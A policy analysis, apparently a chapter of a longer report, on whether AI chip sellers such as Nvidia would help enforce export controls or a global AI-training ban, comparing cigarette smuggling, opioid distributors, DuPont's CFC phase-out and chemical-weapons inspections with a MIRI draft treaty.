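Joossens, Gilmore and colleagues (2015) point out in *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* that tobacco companies make their profit when they sell to a trader, whether or not the cigarettes are later sold legally. Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell (2018) explain in *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* that smuggling can also increase sales, because untaxed cigarettes are cheaper, and that it gets brands into markets closed by trade barriers. Companies then cite the smuggling as a reason to cut tobacco taxes. Both papers come from researchers who want to keep the industry out of public policy, but part of their evidence is the companies' own documents and guilty pleas.

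Between 1989 and 1994, Canadian manufacturers legally exported cigarettes to the United States, and smugglers brought them back through Indigenous reserves without paying Canadian tax. Tobacco Tactics' *Imperial Tobacco Canada* quotes an internal document from April 1994 that attributes the company's recovery to making its main brands "available in smuggled channels". In 2008, 14 years after the last of the offences, Imperial Tobacco Canada and Rothmans, Benson & Hedges each pleaded guilty to one count of helping others to sell or possess unstamped tobacco. The Government of Canada (2008) put their fines and civil settlements at C$1.15 billion.

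Imperial Tobacco Canada's parent, British American Tobacco (BAT), also profited from smuggling in China. In *Key to the Future*, Lee and Collin (2006) used BAT's internal papers to show that the trade there amounted to billions of dollars. *The “Ultimate Prize” for Big Tobacco*, a commentary on their study, reports that BAT's code word for the trade was "transit" and that it brought in 25 percent of BAT Industries' profits.

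British members of parliament inferred smuggling from trade volumes. They accused Imperial Tobacco Group of exporting large quantities of cigarettes to places such as Andorra and Kaliningrad when it "must have known" that the cigarettes could not be for people there (Accountancy Age's *PAC slams cigarette company over lost taxes* (2003)). US officials reasoned similarly about OBON, the Thai company that bought servers needing more electricity than it had.

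Voluntary cooperation had already failed in Italy. The authorities banned sales of Marlboro in 1992 because they believed Philip Morris was complicit in smuggling, but lifted the ban for lack of evidence. The company and the government then signed a memorandum on preventing smuggling. Estimated sales of smuggled cigarettes doubled by 1998, and a parliamentary committee later concluded that the memorandum had created only "an illusion of good collaboration", according to *Progress in combating cigarette smuggling*.

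### The 2004 agreement with Philip Morris

Starting in 2000, the European Community and ten member states sued Philip Morris and other manufacturers in New York. US courts dismissed the smuggling claims under the "revenue rule", which lets them decline to enforce another country's taxes, but left other claims open. Philip Morris settled in July 2004. It agreed to pay $1 billion over 12 years, regardless of how much smuggling continued, plus a further amount for each large seizure of its genuine cigarettes.

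The text published by the European Commission (2004) sets out what happens after customs officers seize at least 50,000 cigarettes:

1. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, sends the company a notice of the seizure.
2. The company may inspect the cigarettes within 30 days, and has another 30 days to state whether they are genuine or counterfeit.
3. If they are genuine, it must disclose what it knows about where it made them, which country they were meant for, who bought them first and how that buyer paid.
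4. It pays all the tax that a legal sale would have raised, less any tax already paid.
5. If genuine seizures that year have passed a set baseline, it pays four times that amount on top.

The company owes this money even if it did nothing wrong, so it gains nothing from ignorance, unlike a chip seller, whose liability depends largely on what it knew.

OLAF estimates that a container of 10 million cigarettes carries about €2 million in tax, so a seizure costs the company about €4 for each pack of 20. The European Commission's *Technical Assessment of the Experiences with Applying the Anti-Contraband and Anti-Counterfeit Agreement* (2016) later argued that such payments far exceed the profit from selling to questionable customers. That comparison holds only for seized containers, and officers miss most smuggled ones. Suppose the payment is five times the company's profit and officers intercept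 10 percent of smuggled cigarettes, a rate the Commission thinks is probably too high. On average, the company pays back half of its profit on diverted cigarettes and keeps the rest. Above the baseline, it would pay back two and a half times its profit.

Philip Morris never had to pay the higher rate. The original baseline was 90 million cigarettes a year. Member states seized 116 million genuine Philip Morris cigarettes in 2006 and 123 million in 2009, but the agreement excluded some of these, including seizures in newer member states and cigarettes made before 2004. A later change extended the payments to all member states and raised the baseline to 450 million, which removed most of the remaining threat of the higher rate.

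The agreement also required Philip Morris to put a scannable code on each master case of 10,000 cigarettes, sell only to customers it had vetted, and limit supplies to what smokers in the intended market were likely to buy. Tracking typically stopped at the first buyer, and Nvidia has a similar gap in what it knows about later sales.

### What evaluations of the agreement found

Seizures of genuine Philip Morris cigarettes fell from 116 million in 2006 to 19 million in 2014, according to the European Commission. Total cigarette seizures fell by much less, so weaker policing is unlikely to explain the whole decline. The Commission says it cannot prove that its agreement with Philip Morris caused the fall, but considers it plausible that better control of the company's supply chain and stronger enforcement together pushed smugglers towards other brands. The overall black market did not shrink,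 because smugglers switched to "cheap whites", little-known brands that typically have no legal distribution in the EU.

Joossens and colleagues are much more critical. Philip Morris itself judged whether the seized cigarettes were genuine, and it had to pay only if they were. In 2011 it classified 92 percent of the seized cigarettes carrying its brands as counterfeit, yet a study it had commissioned estimated that only 16 percent of the illicit Philip Morris cigarettes smoked in the EU were counterfeit. No independent laboratory analysed any cigarettes seized under the agreements before November 2013.

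The Commission found no evidence of false reports, and one large member state had checked 124 of the manufacturers' judgments and found no errors. Large seizures may also contain an unusually high share of counterfeits. Nothing here proves that the manufacturers were dishonest, but it was unwise to let a company decide whether it owed money.

Smugglers also made the payments less effective by switching to smaller loads. In Poland, the average seizure in 2011 was about 5,200 cigarettes, roughly a tenth of the amount that triggered a payment. By 2012, Philip Morris and two of the three other manufacturers with similar agreements had paid about €71 million for seizures. The third, BAT, had paid nothing. Joossens and colleagues calculate that the payments were only 0.08 percent of the tax that the EU and its members lost to illicit cigarettes. Some of that loss came from other companies' products,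 but Gilmore and colleagues put the large manufacturers' share of the illicit market at 74 percent or more in this period. If they were responsible for 74 percent of the loss, the payments would still be only about 0.11 percent of the tax lost on their products.

Philip Morris also tried to influence how governments tracked cigarettes. Three months after signing the agreement, it applied for a patent on a coding system called Codentify. In 2010 it licensed the system free to its main competitors, and the companies promoted it to governments together. An international protocol adopted in 2012 prohibits governments from delegating tracking to the tobacco industry. The Commission let the Philip Morris agreement lapse in July 2016, as the European Parliament had wanted, according to EUobserver. Nvidia's preference for its own Fleet Intelligence tool over a legal mandate raises a similar question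 about who should control the data.

Seizure payments would be harder to apply to AI chips because they depend on the importing country to seize the goods. European customs officers seize contraband cigarettes because their governments lose tax on them. China benefits from smuggled chips, so it has little reason to seize them or report their serial numbers to Washington. The United States would have to rely on chips intercepted in transit, and most smuggled chips would never trigger a payment. Lost tax also gave the EU a simple basis for setting the payment for each diverted cigarette, but there is no equivalent for chips. However, a chip's cryptographic key would make it much easier to tell whether a seized product was genuine.

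### Opioid distributors and suspicious orders

American drug distributors buy medicines from manufacturers and sell them to pharmacies. The law requires them to detect suspicious orders for opioid painkillers and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). McKesson, one of the three largest distributors, agreed in 2008 to pay a civil penalty of $13.25 million for failing to do this, and then designed a new compliance programme.

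The programme produced very few reports. Between June 2008 and May 2013, McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances in Colorado and reported 16 of them as suspicious. All 16 related to one incident involving a customer it had recently dropped, according to DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement* (2017). McKesson was supposed to limit how much of certain drugs each pharmacy could buy in a month. The government alleged that the Colorado distribution centre got around these limits to avoid reporting orders. Vermont, which sued McKesson and its competitor Cardinal Health, alleged that distributors ignored or raised order limits and profited from the extra sales (Fox Business' *Large drug distributor settles with Trump admin*).

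In January 2017 McKesson agreed to pay $150 million over similar violations, more than 11 times the first penalty. It also had to stop selling controlled substances from distribution centres in Colorado, Ohio, Michigan and Florida for several years. DEA's *McKesson Settlement* (2017) describes the suspensions as among the most severe sanctions a distributor had ever accepted. But KPBS (2017) notes that the DEA staggered them, which weakened their effect. McKesson could presumably supply some of the affected pharmacies from its other centres.

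The company told Fortune (2017) that it had settled "in the interest of moving beyond disagreements" about its compliance. It has categorically denied any criminal behaviour.

For years the fines did little because they were slow and were not tied to the number of pills sold. Reporting an order could lose a company the customer, while the penalty for not reporting was uncertain and might come years later. Managers may also have had little fear of prison. Former DEA investigators told the Washington Post and 60 Minutes that they had enough evidence to bring a criminal case against McKesson, but that the agency's lawyers preferred to settle, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Washington Post and 60 Minutes question McKesson’s 2017 $150-million fine*.

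The DEA was also slow to revoke distributors' licences. It took years to revoke that of a smaller company, Morris & Dickson, which used the time to revamp its compliance systems and seek a settlement. PBS's *Wholesale drug distributor that failed to flag suspicious opioid orders* reports that the three largest distributors paid the federal government more than $1 billion in fines and penalties, and agreed to pay $21 billion over 18 years to resolve other claims. The settlement comes to nearly $1.2 billion a year between them, a much stronger incentive than McKesson's first penalty, but most of the sales were long past by then.

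McKesson says it has made significant changes to its monitoring since 2013, though it is hard to tell from the company's word alone. If it did, it changed its conduct before the second settlement, perhaps because it expected a larger penalty.

A drug distributor can recognize a suspicious order more easily than a chip vendor can. A pharmacy usually orders the same drugs every month for a local population, so a sudden increase stands out, whereas a new cloud company may place one enormous order in an industry where rapid growth is common. The pharmacies also bought directly from the distributor and were in the United States, where the DEA could inspect them. A smuggled chip may pass through several foreign companies before reaching its end user.

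But McKesson's 16 reports show how the reporting duty in the Chip Security Act could fail. A company that decides for itself what counts as suspicious may report almost nothing unless somebody checks the orders it left out.

### DuPont and the end of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, food packaging and electronics manufacturing, damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited their production, and later revisions turned the limits into a phase-out.

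DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was at first the leading opponent of controls on them. From 1975 to 1986 it organized industry opposition and publicly denied that the science justified cuts, according to Smith (1998). Between 1986 and 1988 it lobbied for a binding international agreement and tried to strengthen it. In March 1988 it announced that it would phase out its production.

One obstacle, DuPont had explained in the *DuPont position statement* (1986), was that neither the market nor government policy had given companies enough reason to bring CFC substitutes to market. To use invented prices, suppose a kilogram of CFCs sells for $1 and earns its maker 5 cents, while a kilogram of a substitute sells for $4 and earns 80 cents. Few customers will pay $4 while CFCs are legal, and a company that stops making CFCs on its own will lose its customers to competitors. If every producer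 has to stop, customers must buy the substitute or redesign their products, and the substitute's maker earns 16 times as much on each kilogram it sells as it did on CFCs.

In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that DuPont's economic interests helped shape the international rules on CFCs. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers a chance at new, more profitable markets. Mostafa Tolba, a former head of the United Nations Environment Programme, observed that patents no longer protected CFCs. According to *Du Pont*, a critical history of the company, he said a worldwide phase-out gave companies an equal opportunity to sell "new, more profitable compounds".

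Profit only partly explains DuPont's commitment, because the company made it before it had substitutes ready for the main uses. In 1988 DuPont said these substitutes were at least five years away, and it faced strong foreign competition to develop them (Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). By the end of 1989 its researchers had filed 20 patents on a new family of refrigerants, and it introduced the first products in 1991 (ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*).

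Political pressure mattered too. Scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer, and Congress was considering rules stricter than the Montreal Protocol. American rules alone would have restricted DuPont while leaving its foreign competitors free to sell CFCs, so it had good reason to prefer an international agreement. Shortly before DuPont's announcement, three senators had written to remind it of an earlier promise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

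Makers of substitutes later pressed governments to act against smuggled CFCs. Smugglers could still get CFCs cheaply because developing countries had more time to phase them out. In the example, the substitute's maker loses 80 cents on each kilogram of its product that smuggled CFCs replace. A company that has stopped making CFCs earns nothing from the smuggled goods and cannot incriminate itself by reporting them. It therefore has a much clearer interest in enforcement than a cigarette company asked to investigate its own customers.

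But historians have concentrated on the treaty. Falkner (2005), for example, argues that business played a key part in strengthening it between 1988 and 1995, and that companies using CFCs became more important as the rules took effect. The CFC case is therefore better evidence that producers will support a ban than that they will help catch smugglers.

Nvidia has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. Refrigerator makers needed a cooling fluid, and another chemical could serve without doing the same damage to the ozone layer. Buyers of AI chips want computing power, which the export rules are meant to deny to some of them. Any chip that served those buyers equally well would raise the same concern. DuPont was also giving up a product that was becoming less profitable, while Nvidia's chips are still highly profitable.

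### Chemical companies and weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and allows international inspectors into civilian plants, because some industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 193 members had more than 90 percent of US capacity for making basic chemicals, supported the treaty when the US Senate considered it in 1997. It had done so for more than a decade, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*.

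The association's president, Fred Webber, told senators that the industry had at first shared many of the concerns of the treaty's critics, especially about protecting confidential business information. It had then helped write the rules on inspections and record-keeping and had tested them repeatedly (Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*). This work gave companies a chance to make the inspections tolerable and gave negotiators practical advice about how chemical plants operate.

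The industry also wanted to protect its exports, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC* reports Webber's warning that staying out could cost American companies "hundreds of millions in overseas sales". That was less than 2 percent of the industry's $60 billion in exports. But companies had almost no commercial interest in chemical weapons, so even a modest threat to their legal sales was a reason to support the ban.

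The industry's reputation probably mattered too. Chemical companies had received years of bad publicity over Agent Orange, a defoliant the US military used in Vietnam, and supporting the treaty was a way to improve their image.

Some businesses opposed the treaty. Opponents estimated that it would affect as many as 7,700 companies, while supporters put the figure at about 2,000. Opponents also argued that inspections could expose trade secrets and that smaller manufacturers would suffer most, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Main Positions and Issues*. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* attributed the association's support to the prospect of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. The two sides disagreed about whether this trade was harmless, but both thought that exports helped explain the industry's position.

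The industry kept supporting the treaty after it took effect. The International Council of Chemical Associations, which represents chemical companies worldwide, has advised suppliers to flag products on the treaty's lists so laboratories know what they are buying. It has also urged companies to adopt a single policy covering records, declarations and export controls.

Chip vendors have much more to lose from strict controls than chemical companies did. A smuggler pays at least as much for an AI chip as a lawful buyer, and Nvidia receives its price either way. Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention protected chemical companies' access to foreign customers, whereas tighter chip controls take customers away. Inspections would also be harder, because chip inspectors would need access to buyers' data centres abroad. The convention's inspectors visit plants that make or handle listed chemicals,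 usually with the government's cooperation. China accepted inspections under the convention but has objected to location tracking in American chips.

### The three conditions compared

| Case | Substitute to sell | Payment for each diverted unit | Legal trade remaining | What producers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | No | None before 2004, then only for large seizures of genuine goods | Almost all | Supplied smuggling routes, then tightened controls under the agreement |
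| Prescription opioids | No | No, only occasional fines and settlements | Almost all | Reported very few suspicious orders for years |
| CFCs | Yes, though still in development when DuPont changed sides | No | Little in richer countries after 1995, more in developing ones | Fought controls, then supported a phase-out |
| Chemicals with weapons uses | None needed, since companies had almost no weapons sales to replace | No | Almost all | Helped to write and test inspection rules |

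Four cases are too few to prove a general rule, but they suggest that the amount of legal trade producers keep is a poor guide to how they will behave. Cigarette makers, opioid distributors and chemical companies all kept nearly all of their legal trade, but only the chemical companies welcomed close supervision. The chemical companies could protect their exports by supporting the treaty while giving up almost no income. A cigarette maker or opioid distributor that turned away doubtful buyers lost real sales.

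Having a substitute probably made a large difference to DuPont, although it changed sides only when new regulation was likely. The evidence on payments for diverted units is weaker because it comes only from cigarettes, where producers often paid less than they could earn from diversion and judged for themselves whether they owed anything. Even so, seizures of genuine Philip Morris cigarettes fell sharply under the agreement. After McKesson received a $13.25 million penalty, which did not rise with each further unreported order, its Colorado operation reported almost nothing for five years.

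## Whether sellers would cooperate more under a global ban

Whether sellers of AI chips would cooperate more under a global ban depends on whether the agreement still lets them sell chips. They have tens of billions of dollars of lawful sales that evidence of smuggling could put at risk. If an agreement ended those sales, sellers might cooperate more because they would have no sales left to protect. But an agreement can halt dangerous AI development and still allow chip sales, which would leave that incentive in place.

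The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction, published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025. No government has adopted it, and its drafters acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

### What the draft treaty would do with chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban the use of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual calculations by a chip) to train an AI model. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Companies could keep running existing models, so AI chips would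 still have a lawful use.

Most of the enforcement concerns hardware because software is much harder to monitor, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains. The table lists the main provisions on chips.

| Chips or activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Existing clusters above 16 H100 equivalents | Owners keep the chips but must house them in monitored facilities within 120 days |
| Smaller sets of chips | May stay where they are unless someone combines or networks them |
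| New production | Continues in factories that inspectors can monitor and stops elsewhere; the coalition may cap annual output |
| Sales within and between member countries | Normally approved, with tracking and 14 days' notice of each transfer |
| Sales to anyone outside the coalition | Normally refused |
| Design of faster or more efficient AI chips | Restricted |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly two years to reach the forbidden amount of training. Under a schedule in an appendix to the draft, governments would find clusters above 10,000 H100 equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Finding the smallest could take two years.

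Scher and colleagues also describe a stricter alternative, in which governments would ban the production of all new AI chips if they could not monitor factories or prevent smuggling. Monitored trade and a production ban would give sellers very different reasons to cooperate.

### The argument for cooperation

The argument runs as follows:

1. Sellers resist policing because evidence of smuggling endangers their legal sales.
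2. A global ban would end those sales.
3. Sellers would therefore stop resisting and help to enforce the ban.

Even if the statements about motives and sales are true, it doesn't quite follow that sellers would cooperate more under a global ban. A company that loses nothing by reporting smuggling still has to pay people to look for it and gains nothing when they find it, so ending its legal sales might only make it indifferent to smuggling.

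The account of why sellers resist is plausible, and Nvidia's denials and lobbying fit it, but it omits two motives that would remain under a ban. Compliance costs money, and a report about past sales could expose the company and its executives to prosecution. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) quotes Representative Brian Mast, who accused Huang of "willful blindness" after interviewing him. If Mast is right and the reason was fear of liability, an executive in Huang's position would have just as much reason to avoid looking into smuggling once the legal market was gone.

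Legal sales also help enforcement by giving buyers a reason to comply. In May 2025 Huang said that buyers watched themselves carefully because "everybody would like to continue to buy Nvidia technology", CBS News reported. Megaspeed blocked inspections even though it risked losing its supplier, which suggests that he overestimated this incentive. Still, cutting off supply is one of the few penalties a vendor can impose on a foreign customer, and a production ban would remove it.

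### The trade that would stay legal

MIRI's draft treaty would allow legal sales to continue, and might even restore some that Nvidia has lost. China would be a founding member of the coalition, so sales to monitored data centres there would normally be approved. The United States could keep its own export controls but would have less reason to, because inspectors from both countries would be monitoring how the chips were used.

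A global ban would change who wants smuggled chips. A Chinese company that only wanted to run existing models could buy chips openly and accept the monitoring. The remaining illicit buyers would mostly want to train forbidden models or hide their work from inspectors. There would probably be fewer of them, but they would be more dangerous and perhaps willing to pay more.

How many chips vendors could still sell would depend on the output cap, which Scher and colleagues intend to allow for replacing old chips and "modest expansion". Suppose the coalition permitted only replacements, chip sales had doubled every year before the ban, and each chip lasted five years. In the first year of the ban, owners would replace only the chips they had bought five years earlier, equal to about 6 percent of sales in the year before the ban. Over the first five years, replacements would average 39 percent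 of those sales a year. If Nvidia's revenue of $215.9 billion in the year to January 2026 fell to the same percentages, it would be about $13 billion in the first year and would average $84 billion a year over the five years. These figures are rough because Nvidia also sells other products and companies might not replace chips they had used for training.

All of this trade would depend on one monitoring system. If a seller reported that 5,000 chips had vanished between the factory and a monitored data centre, the coalition might lower the output cap, or conclude that monitoring had failed and move to a production ban. The seller would therefore still have a reason to play down leaks, and each leak could put more of its business at risk than before.

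Sellers would also have new limits to design around. A cluster counts as large if its TPP exceeds 253,184 or its memory exceeds 1,280 GB, the figures for 16 H100s. Each B200 in Nvidia's own eight-chip servers has a TPP of about 36,000 and 180 GB of memory, so one server exceeds both limits. A seven-chip version would have a TPP of about 252,000 and 1,260 GB of memory, so a buyer could keep it unregistered if no other AI chips were in the building or on the network.

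MIRI has already closed one gap of this kind. Its original draft counted only computing power, so a buyer could have kept 106 H20s, which have little computing power but 96 GB of memory each, outside the monitoring system. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a memory limit, which reduces the number to 13. It focused on evaders who link many small clusters over the internet, and estimates that the limit nearly doubles their costs and makes them use five times as many sites. The gap took about five months to find, at a time when no company was selling products designed to exploit it.

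The draft's restrictions on research would prevent Nvidia from responding to a limit by developing a faster chip, as it has done before, but they might not stop it from selling existing chips in smaller boxes. Governments would have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice buyers who collect those boxes, which would require the sellers' records.

### The model without lawful buyers

The illustrative model of a seller's choices can show what would happen if a ban did end all legal sales. In the original example, a seller considers a suspect order worth $100 million, with a 70 percent margin and a possible $200 million fine for a violation.

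With no legal sales at risk, disclosing somebody else's smuggling costs the seller nothing, compared with $100 million before. This supports the argument for cooperation. But the seller can no longer offer refused chips to another lawful customer. Its expected loss from refusing rises from $7 million to the full $70 million of profit:

$70 million ÷ $200 million = 35 percent

Refusing now pays only if the chance of a fine is above 35 percent, ten times the earlier threshold. At the original example's 5 percent chance, the expected penalty for shipping is $10 million, so a seller that cares only about money ships the chips and is $60 million better off. Once it has shipped them, disclosure is no longer free, because the seller would be reporting its own crime.

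The $70 million figure assumes that the seller can recover its production costs, for instance by cancelling orders with its suppliers. If the chips are already in its warehouse, it has spent that money and would lose the whole $100 million by refusing the order. The chance of a fine must then exceed 50 percent to deter the sale. Server makers' thin margins give them little reason to accept suspect orders today, but a server maker left with $90 million of unsaleable parts would be under as much pressure to sell as Nvidia.

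| Situation | Chance of lawful resale | Loss from refusing | Chance of a fine needed for refusal to pay | Cost of disclosing a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 90% | $7 million | 3.5% | $100 million |
| No legal sales, production costs recoverable | 0% | $70 million | 35% | $0 |
| No legal sales, chips already in stock | 0% | $100 million | 50% | $0 |
| Monitored trade, output capped below demand | 90% | $7 million | 3.5% | About $400 million |

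The figures for monitored trade are based on the assumption that a cap keeps chips scarce, so the seller can easily find another approved buyer. They also use $84 billion of legal sales and the same half a percentage point of added risk as before. On these numbers, refusing a sale costs the seller little under monitored trade and disclosure costs it a lot, while the reverse is true under a complete ban on sales.

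Black-market prices could make it even harder for sellers to refuse. If illicit buyers paid double, chips that cost $30 million to make would bring in $200 million, a profit of $170 million. A $200 million fine would need an 85 percent chance of being imposed to deter the sale. If regulators based the fine on the price actually paid, it would be $400 million, and the required chance would fall to 42.5 percent. The legal maximum of twice the transaction's value could allow the larger fine if investigators discover the real price.

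Black-market prices might well rise under a global ban. A black market already operates, and Transformer reported that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell H100s. A production ban would reduce the supply of chips. CNAS (2023) found that the performance per dollar of leading AI chips was doubling about every two years, so a smuggled chip soon faces much better competition. If restrictions stopped anyone from designing better chips, a smuggled chip would hold its value until it wore out. Under monitored trade, lawful supply to China would push prices down.

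### Staff, insiders and chips already sold

A vendor that has lost most of its revenue may no longer have a motive to hide evidence of smuggling, but it could also lose the people who know where to find that evidence. It would probably dismiss many of its employees, and those who trace missing chips bring in no money. Nvidia's trade compliance team was small even when the company was earning record profits. Somebody would also have to keep paying for Fleet Intelligence.

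Fines would also lose force, because the threat of a $200 million fine does little to deter a company that is close to bankruptcy and can't pay it. Shareholders with little left to lose might prefer one last profitable sale.

Insiders would be more tempted to help smugglers under a global ban. A tenth of the traders' alleged $21.2 million profit in the Taiwanese case would be about $2 million, which is as much as the salesperson in the earlier example would pay to avoid conviction. A bribe of that size would make up for the conviction even if the employee were certain to go to prison. Someone about to lose their job because the industry was shutting down might accept less, since their career would be ending anyway.

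The same layoffs could produce informants, since dismissed employees have little reason to stay loyal. The draft treaty protects employees, contractors and suppliers who report hidden chips, makes confidentiality agreements unenforceable against such reports, and offers asylum to them and their families. It does not pay them, though Scher and colleagues note that governments could, and that this might look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

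Even a fully cooperative vendor could do little about chips it no longer controls. According to the draft, smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The low end is enough for 6,250 sets of 16, each too small to require monitoring. Refusing new orders would not recover any of these chips, but the vendor could still provide information about where they first went.

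### Lobbying before and after a ban

The prospect of a ban would give sellers more reason to hide smuggling, at least until it took effect, because evidence that chips were spreading out of control would strengthen the case for a treaty that threatened nearly all of Nvidia's revenue. If a disclosure raised the chance of losing $215.9 billion of annual sales by only 0.1 percentage points, it would have an expected cost of $216 million, more than twice the figure in the original example. Sellers and buyers would also want to complete orders before the ban began, as may have happened in the Super Micro case.

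This period could be long. MIRI describes a path in which the United States and China first track their own chips, then exchange information about powerful AI systems, and only later negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. Each step would give chip companies another chance to argue for delay.

Sellers could afford to lobby against a ban even if they were unlikely to delay it. A ban that wiped out Nvidia's operating income would cost the company $63.7 billion a quarter, so spending $100 million on lobbying would pay for itself if it raised the chance of a three-month delay by 0.16 percentage points.

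Nvidia also has unusual access to the US government. WXXI News reports that the White House advised Huang on his congressional testimony and reminded him to be "thoughtful" in his answers. Huang has said the White House asked for his ballroom donation. President Trump wanted Huang back partly to steady the share price. A ban would probably hurt the shares much more than Huang's resignation did, so a president with the same concern might resist a ban without much lobbying.

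Repealing the treaty once it was in force would be harder than delaying it. Amendments would need the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If the other members enforced this, a vendor that persuaded a government to leave would not regain its old market.

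Lobbyists would be more likely to influence the details. Either government could veto a lower cluster limit or a stricter inspection method, except for emergency changes lasting up to 30 days. A company could keep a loophole open by persuading one government to use its veto.

A vendor campaigning to repeal the ban might also publicize smuggling. Cigarette companies cited smuggling to argue for lower taxes, and a chip company could cite it to argue that the ban had failed. Governments would learn about the smuggling, but they would have reason to ask why the company had let it grow.

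### Chipmakers in other countries

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues, as Huang has, that export controls help foreign competitors. It recommends letting Nvidia and AMD sell China highly capable chips, though not their best, to weaken China's incentive to develop its own. A treaty that also limited Huawei would partly answer this concern. If China monitored its factories as strictly as the United States and Taiwan monitored theirs, Huawei could not simply take the customers Nvidia gave up.

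Sellers' cooperation under a global ban is hard to guarantee. A Chinese chipmaker would probably follow its government's wishes. If Beijing wanted a secret AI project, the company could hardly refuse to supply it, and could hardly report the chips as missing. The same concern applies to American companies and a secret US project. The draft lets the two governments run their own intelligence operations, but a short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the approval of the whole Executive Council. Initially, China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory.

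Companies outside the coalition could gain from the restrictions. CSIS warns that strict American terms could create openings for chipmakers in Europe and Israel, and compares this with how allies have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter because of US control over its software. The draft tries to prevent this by denying outsiders both AI chips and the machines for making them. This makes it hard to build an independent industry, but a country that already had suitable factories could keep selling.

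Competition may help enforcement in one way, because Nvidia and Huawei would each have a strong reason to report chips missing from the other's supply chain. That motive is more dependable than either company's willingness to expose its own leaks.

### Measures that would give sellers a reason to help

MIRI's draft has no fine for a vendor whose chips go missing and no criminal liability for its executives. Its penalties for individuals concern forbidden research, and member countries would decide how to enforce most of the chip rules. *Local detours on a narrow path* makes a similar criticism of a different AI treaty plan, calling its logic clear-headed but its treatment of political enforcement and incentives too abstract.

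The draft includes factory monitoring, which may matter more than the vendor's goodwill. Inspectors would follow each chip through manufacture, packaging and assembly until someone installed it in a declared cluster. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this practical, since TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips. If inspectors noticed 80 percent of diverted shipments and half of those led to a fine, the chance of a fine would be 40 percent, just above the 35 percent in the model. The vendor would then have good reason to refuse the sale even with no other buyer. But monitoring new production would not cover chips sold before the ban.

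A government buy-back of unsold chips would replace the lawful customers that a ban removed. If the government paid 90 percent of the normal price, refusing the $100 million order would cost the seller $10 million, and a chance of a fine above 5 percent would be enough to deter the sale. Reimbursing production costs would be enough for a server maker that had spent $90 million, but not for Nvidia, which would have spent $30 million and would still lose $70 million by refusing.

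Scher and colleagues suggest compensating owners who bring in their chips, and point out that the US Constitution requires this when the government takes private property. They also suggest buying broken chips at a low price so that nobody can repair them in secret. A buyer of last resort would need to test the chips, or it might pay for dummies like those in the Super Micro case.

A treaty would make it more workable to charge sellers for each diverted chip that inspectors find, because China would be obliged to search for large clusters and register the chips' serial numbers where available. Sixteen H100s cost $500,000, or about $31,000 each, and at a 70 percent margin the seller earns roughly $22,000 per chip. If inspectors found one diverted chip in five, the seller would have to pay more than $109,000 for each chip found to remove the profit. If they found half, $44,000 would be enough.

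Governments could collect the money in advance in case a vendor goes bankrupt. The vendor would pay a deposit on every chip and get it back when inspectors certified that the chip had been destroyed. The draft already requires inspectors to oversee this destruction. The vendor would then have a financial reason to track each chip until it is destroyed.

**Personal criminal liability.** At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren told Huang that if he had committed crimes, he should be "prosecuted to the full extent of the law", The Korea Times reported. Executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, so this threat would still work after the company had run out of money. But an offence that depends on what executives knew encourages them not to find out. It would be better to make them personally responsible for regularly counting the company's chips and punish them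 for skipping or falsifying the count.

Under the draft, governments would rely heavily on several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, to find clusters above 1,000 H100 equivalents by the tenth day. Singapore was still complaining about Super Micro's cooperation 14 months after it first asked for help. Governments would need to collect the records before the ban, while the companies still had staff who could explain them.

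The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips* reports that Super Micro supplied ALX Solutions with more than 200 H100s. ALX's operators allegedly sent chips to freight companies in Southeast Asia, but the payments came directly from mainland China and Hong Kong. US officials could not find the supposed recipient of one $28.4 million shipment to Singapore. Super Micro's records would lead investigators to ALX, but investigators would need shipping and bank records to trace the chips further.

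Companies might destroy or withhold incriminating records. Governments could offer to waive civil fines for sales that a company reported before a deadline and impose the maximum fine for any they discovered later. Some wrongdoers would escape punishment, but that may be acceptable if it helps governments find the chips.

### Verifiable chips as a substitute product

DuPont supported a phase-out of CFCs when it could expect to sell replacements. Export controls give chip vendors no similar incentive, but a treaty could create one by requiring chips whose use inspectors can check remotely. Existing chips lack secure ways to allow such checks, and Scher and colleagues think the technology could take two to five years to develop.

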